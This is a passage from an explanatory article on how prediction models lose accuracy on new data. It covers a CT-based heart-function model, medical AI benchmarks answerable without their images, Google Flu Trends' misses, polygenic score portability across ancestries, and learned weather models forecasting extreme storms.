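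Accuracy also fell little for a model that uses a chest CT scan to estimate whether the heart pumps abnormally weakly. Raikhelkar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction*, trained it on about 26,000 scans from Columbia University's medical centre in New York, each paired with an ultrasound of the same patient's heart. Its AUC was 0.786 on other patients at Columbia and 0.762 at Weill Cornell, which belongs to the same hospital network. The AUC fell further, to 0.742, on patients who came to Columbia after the training period.

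The model also made fewer mistakes than specialist radiologists. It was wrong about 13 of 90 Columbia scans, compared with 37 and 18 for two radiologists, and about 15 of 100 Weill Cornell scans, compared with 43 for one of them. But only about one patient in six had a weak heart, so answering "normal" every time would have produced roughly 14 errors at Columbia and 17 at Weill Cornell. Radiologists also don't normally judge the heart's pumping from this kind of scan.

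Maps of the image regions that most influenced the model highlighted enlarged hearts and fluid in the lungs, which are signs of heart failure. They also highlighted pacemaker wires, wires from earlier chest surgery and scars from intensive care. These cues work at both hospitals and may have helped the model keep its accuracy, but they are less useful for finding people with undiagnosed heart failure, which is the model's purpose. Researchers could test how well it finds these people by measuring its accuracy only on patients with no trace of heart treatment.

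### Answering medical questions without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on leading general-purpose AI models. They took medical journal questions that combine a picture with a short text and removed the pictures, which the questions seem to require. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell only from about 81% to 68%.

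Some of those answers were legitimate, because a patient's age and symptoms can be enough to suggest a diagnosis. The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that could not be answered properly without the picture. GPT-5 still got about 38% of them right without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It may have memorized some of the published questions or used hints in the wording of the options.

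*MIRAGE* (2026), by Asadi and colleagues, reports a more extreme case. A model trained without any images ranked first on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays. The questions and answer options evidently contained patterns that predicted the right answer. Leading models that received no image also described one in detail, including signs of disease.

Text-only questions can have the same weakness. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 medical questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right answer. The accuracy of six language models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should have noticed that the diagnosis was missing from the list, though the unusual format might also make the questions harder for doctors.

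These experiments tested models that have since been replaced, and they used exam questions rather than hospital patients. They are stronger evidence about the exams than about how the models would perform in a clinic. A high score on questions that a model can answer without the X-ray is poor evidence that it can read X-rays. But a model that uses hints in the wording may still be able to read X-rays without those hints. Testing this requires new images with confirmed diagnoses and no answer options.

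## Forecasts built from many signals: flu searches, genetic scores and weather

Researchers usually audit a medical model in a few hospitals over a year or two. Flu estimates from Google searches, genetic scores for traits and diseases, and weather forecasts have longer public records. All three combine many signals and have been used in conditions that were missing from their training data.

### How Google Flu Trends chose its searches

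Every week the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but the figure arrives one or two weeks late. Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated the current figure from people's Google searches. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues describe how they built it in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009).

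1. They counted how often people made each of the 50 million most common searches, week by week, as a share of all searches in the same place.
2. They took each search by itself and measured how well it predicted the CDC's figures in nine regions, using weeks left out of the fitting. This took 450 million separate models.
3. They ranked the searches by average correlation and tried adding up different numbers of the top ones. The total of the top 45 fitted the left-out weeks best.
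4. They fitted one formula to that total for all nine regions:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q)

Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45, and logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)). The formula has only two fitted numbers, but most of the system's flexibility lay in choosing 45 searches from 50 million. On 42 weeks of new data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

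All 45 searches concerned flu or related illnesses, although nobody had told the program anything about flu. But 19 of the next 55 were unrelated. Some were about high-school basketball, which Americans play during the flu season. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

Seasonal patterns were a bigger danger here than chance correlations. If flu levels were unrelated from week to week, the best of 50 million irrelevant searches would reach a correlation of less than 0.5 in any one region by chance. But flu rises every winter, and the training data covered only four winters, so any search that peaks in winter would match the CDC's figures well. Because the data included no outbreak at another time of year, the method couldn't distinguish searches prompted by flu from searches prompted by winter.

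### The misses of 2009 and 2012–13

In spring 2009 a new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, reached the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits in the first wave, while Flu Trends estimated a peak of 1.5%. Its estimates included only about 3% of the visits above the seasonal norm.

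Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, examined which searches caused the model's low estimates. Searches about complications of flu, such as the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than expected from the level of illness. Searches for "symptoms of flu" were as frequent as expected. The new virus may have caused different complications, and people may search differently in summer. Nearly every category of search gave too low an estimate, so combining them could not cancel the errors.

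In September 2009, Google released a new version that used about 160 searches and included the first months of the pandemic in its training data. It estimated the autumn peak at 7.1%, close to the true 7.7%. Three years later it erred in the opposite direction, estimating 10.6% at the peak of the 2012–13 season, when the CDC's figure was 6.1%. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

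Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that worried but healthy people might search for flu and inflate the estimates. Heavy news coverage probably caused this in the winter of 2012–13, but it can't easily explain two years of overestimates. Google had also changed its search page. In June 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both features could increase flu searches without any increase in illness. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the errors. Google never published the 45 searches, so outside researchers could not confirm the explanation.

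High correlations had made the system look more reliable than it was. Olson and colleagues found that the original model explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the first swine flu wave, even though it missed nearly all of the extra illness. Cook and colleagues, who left out two weeks of intense news coverage, found a correlation of only 0.29. Correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are the right size, so estimates of 2%, 3% and 4% correlate perfectly with true figures of 12%, 13% and 14%.

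### Last week's figure as a forecast

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single number, the CDC's latest figure for the share of doctor visits related to flu, as this week's forecast. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Flu Trends by 0.38. The CDC revises its figures for weeks after publishing them, so using the revised figures could have made the rule look more accurate than it was. With the figures as first released, the average errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Flu Trends.

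Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the rule's success to its simplicity, which protects it against fitting noise in old data. Castle (2021) replies in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* that the rule won because it adapts. Suppose the average level of flu visits jumps from 2% to 5%. A formula fitted to the old level can be about 3 percentage points too low every week until someone updates it, but the rule is too low for only one week because it repeats the previous week's figure. That figure already reflects everything that affected flu visits that week, including causes nobody has measured.

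The rule also has weaknesses. When nothing has changed, it carries last week's random noise into this week's estimate, which doubles the variance of the error. It also lags behind a growing epidemic, so if visits rise by 25% a week, its estimate is 20% too low every week. Castle's explanation fits the evidence better, because a more complex model that also adapts does better than the rule. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model from 100 search terms and the past year's flu levels. Every week they refitted it to the previous two years of data, using a lasso penalty that kept an average of 14 search terms. The table gives each method's average error as a multiple of the error of the last-figure rule.

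| Method | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season | March 2009 to July 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 0.78 | 5.03 | 1.83 |
| Latest figure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression on the last three figures | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| The same regression plus Flu Trends | 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| Searches and past flu levels, refitted weekly | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The 0.78 for Flu Trends in the pandemic probably overstates its accuracy, because Google may have used the same weeks to train the updated model. But searches do contain useful information about flu. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Flu Trends to a constantly updated model reduced that model's average error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much past data the model used.

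*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019) argues that critics judged the system as a replacement for the CDC's reports, when its developers meant it as a supplement. Kandula and Shaman trained a model to correct each Flu Trends estimate using the previous three weeks of estimates and CDC figures. In 2012–13 this reduced the typical error across the country from about 2.4 percentage points to 0.8. In the other four seasons it reduced the squared error by 44%. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than a forecast based on past CDC figures alone in those four seasons, though not in 2012–13. Google could have made much the same correction at the time, since the CDC published new figures every week.

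### Genetic markers that predict without causing

A *polygenic score* predicts a trait, such as height or the risk of diabetes, by adding up small associations from across the genome. At millions of places in human DNA, people carry zero, one or two copies of a particular *variant*. Researchers test the variants for an association with the trait in a large group of people, give each a weight, and calculate

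score = sum of (weight × number of copies)

Most of these variants are very weak predictors. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) identified 12,111 variants in data on 5.4 million people. Together, the variants accounted for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10% to 20% among people of other ancestries.

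Many variants in a genetic score have no effect themselves. Parents pass on DNA in long blocks, so people who inherit one of these variants usually inherit its neighbours as well. If one of the neighbours affects height, the variant with no effect, called a *marker*, will predict height too. Over many generations the blocks break up and some versions become more common by chance. This happens differently in populations with separate histories, so a marker that nearly always accompanies a causal variant in Britain may accompany it much less often in Nigeria.

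Suppose every marker in a score has a correlation of 0.9 with its causal variant in the training population. In another population the correlations average 0.45, but they vary from marker to marker and a few are negative. If the markers are unrelated to each other and equally common in both populations, the score explains a quarter as much of the variation in the second population as in the first, because (0.45/0.9)² = 0.25. This is true even if the causal variants have the same effects in both. The score doesn't reverse as the 90/10 cue did, because the correlations at thousands of places in the genome change largely independently and their average stays positive.

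How common a variant is also matters. A variant with a frequency of 50% in a population contributes about five times as much variation as one with the same effect and a frequency of 5%. A variant absent from the population contributes none.

### How much accuracy genetic scores lose

Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities*, used British data to test genetic scores for 17 traits. The scores had been built mainly on data from people of European ancestry. They explained about 37% less variation in people of South Asian ancestry than in people of European ancestry, 50% less in people of East Asian ancestry and 78% less in people of African ancestry. At the time, about 79% of participants in genetic studies were of European descent.

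A genetic score becomes gradually less accurate as people differ more genetically from those in the training data. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, measured this genetic distance for each person and found that its correlation with the score's accuracy averaged −0.95 across 84 traits. Accuracy declined even within a single ancestry group. Among patients of European ancestry in Los Angeles, scores were 14% less accurate for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth.

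Groups differ in more than their genes. In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020) found that accuracy varied even among people in Britain with similar ancestry. It varied with sex for blood pressure, with age for body mass index, and with social and economic circumstances for years of schooling. *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability* (2024) reports that genetic distance poorly predicts the size of the error for any one person, and that social and economic measures predict it about as well. This is compatible with the strong correlation that Ding and colleagues found, because average accuracy can fall steadily with genetic distance while individual errors remain widely scattered.

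If broken links are the main problem, scores built from causal variants should transfer better. Ying Wang and colleagues estimated in 2020 that differences in the links and in how often variants occur could explain 70% to 80% of the accuracy lost in people of African ancestry for traits such as body mass index. In *Leveraging fine-mapping and multipopulation training data to improve cross-population polygenic risk scores* (2022), Weissbrod, Kanai and colleagues gave more weight to variants likely to be causal and combined the result with an ordinary score. The combined score was 7% more accurate than a standard method in people of South Asian ancestry and 32% more accurate in people of African ancestry.

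Those gains are relative, so if a score has kept 22% of its original accuracy, a 32% gain raises that to only 29%. Part of the difficulty is finding the causal variants. When two variants always occur together in the training population, more data from that population can't show which one matters, but data from a population where they occur separately can. Recruiting more varied participants therefore makes causal variants easier to identify, as well as improving the weights.

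### Weather forecasts with and without equations

A *physics-based* weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. A *learned* model replaces most or all of these equations with a neural network. Developers train the network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours later, then feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. WeatherNext Cyclones, a learned model from Google DeepMind, uses 84 measurements at each point on a global grid, or roughly 87 million numbers for each moment.

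Learned weather models still depend on physics-based ones. They are usually trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps in old observations. DeepMind's model also needs starting conditions, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces in a similar way.

In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained DeepMind's model on global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. Its five-day forecasts of storm positions in 2023 and 2024 were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the ECMWF's leading physics-based system and 335 km for GenCast, an earlier learned model from DeepMind. For each test year, the researchers retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year, so the training data did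 not include the storms it had to predict.

Its advantage has continued in live use. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The gap was as large as 30% at five days, and the model predicted storm strength about as well as the center did. The center's forecasters had access to the model's predictions, so they would probably have made better five-day forecasts by following them more closely. But part of one season contains few storms, so the size of the gap could change.

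Physics-based models still contribute to forecasts of wind speed. Alet and colleagues compared their learned model with the average of several conventional forecasts that the center uses. The learned model was more accurate than the average for the first days but less accurate further ahead. Combining the two gave an error about 6% lower than the conventional average alone, because the two kinds of model tend to make different mistakes.

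### Removing the strongest storms

Most storms in a test year resemble storms in the training data, so these results don't show what a learned model does with something entirely new. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is absent from the training data. They trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed all storms of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale, from the training data. For others, they removed these storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested each version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

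All the versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so a routine accuracy test would not have distinguished them. But the version trained without any major storms could not forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned from weak storms how strong ones behave. The versions that lacked major storms in only one basin could still forecast them there, because they had learned from storms in other oceans.

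*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The area around the city received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the maximum in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the machine-learning models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

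Sun and colleagues found that similar storms, with at least as much rain, had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere during the training period. They call learning from such storms *translocation*, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. The evidence is less direct than in the FourCastNet experiment because retraining GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms would have taken too much computing power. The result makes sense because air and moisture follow the same physical laws over Dubai as over Texas. The storm was new for Dubai but within the range of storms in the training data, so the data had the overlap that covariate shift requires.

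Learned models can also forecast poorly when a storm's path, rather than its strength, is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, another learned model, predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

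### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (released in 2025, published in 2026), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared the ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The physics-based model had smaller errors on these events, and the learned models predicted too few records. This looked like strong evidence that learned models fail outside the range of their training data.

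Later work suggests that much of the gap came from the kind of forecast these models make. Suppose that on each of 100 similar days there is a 30% chance of 45°C and a 70% chance of 38°C, and the local record is 42°C. A learned model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 40.1°C, every day, which is below the record. A physics-based model run once for each day predicts 45°C on about 30 of the days and 38°C on the others.

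| Forecast | Records caught, out of 30 | False alarms | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average, 40.1°C | 0 | 0 | 10.3 |
| One possible outcome each day | 9 | 21 | 20.6 |

Over all 100 days, the single-outcome forecast has twice the squared error of the other forecast, although it looks better to someone who checks only the 30 days when the record fell. Neither forecast contains more information than the other about which days will break the record, and a forecast that gave a 30% chance each day would be more useful than both.

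*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds the same pattern in real forecasts. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues scored models only when an extreme event occurred, which usually favours physics-based models. Learned models generally do better under scores that penalise false alarms more than misses. The paper concludes that the models' forecasts are similarly informative and differ mainly in how often they predict extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities before comparing them. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including for thresholds that corresponded to new records.

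Newer learned models produce a range of possible outcomes themselves. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared such models with the ECMWF's own set of forecasts. The learned models predicted record-breaking heat over land better in every region and at every lead time tested, and missed fewer records. Weather station measurements confirmed the result. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports a similar advantage for most of the variables and lead times it examined. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and found that two learned models built for live use had a larger advantage near cyclones than over the whole globe.

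These results overturn the general claim that learned models fail on record-breaking weather, but they don't contradict the experiment with the missing storms. A local record is often unremarkable somewhere else, so a model can learn about such weather from another region, as GraphCast apparently did for Dubai. The FourCastNet version that failed had nothing as strong anywhere in its training data. FourCastNet is an older model that gives single forecasts, and newer models might do better with the same storms removed from their training data, but the October 2026 comparisons don't test this. If a warmer climate produces a storm stronger than any on record, there is a clearer reason to trust a physics-based model, because its equations stay the same outside the historical record.

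### How quickly new outcomes can correct a model

| | Flu searches | Genetic scores | Learned weather models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Search habits and Google's search page | Links between markers and causal variants, how common variants are, living conditions | Which events occur, and how strong they are |
| What mostly held | Flu levels this week resemble last week's | The effects of causal variants | The laws of physics |
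| When the outcome is known | After one or two weeks | At once for height, after decades for some diseases | Within hours or days |
| What an update needs | Recent CDC figures | Large new studies in other populations | Another year of weather and storms |

Google got fast feedback on Flu Trends but made little use of it. It replaced the model only in 2009, 2013 and 2014, so the overestimates that began in 2011 continued for about two years. The model that Yang and colleagues refitted weekly missed the peak of the 2012–13 season by one week, compared with about four weeks for Flu Trends.

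Weather models need retraining less often because the relations they learn are stable. DeepMind's yearly updates mainly add examples. Genetic scores are the hardest to correct, because a hospital serving a new population would need outcomes from very many patients to re-estimate thousands of weights. The hospital could adjust the score's overall scale with far fewer patients, which would improve the estimates of risk but not the ranking of patients.

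Even fast feedback can correct a model only after it has made a mistake. Yang and colleagues found that their model underestimated flu when the 2009 pandemic began, because past flu levels pulled its estimate down, and that it corrected itself the following week by giving more weight to searches. A one-week delay is tolerable in flu surveillance, but officials have to decide whether to evacuate a city in a hurricane's path before anyone knows if the forecast was right.
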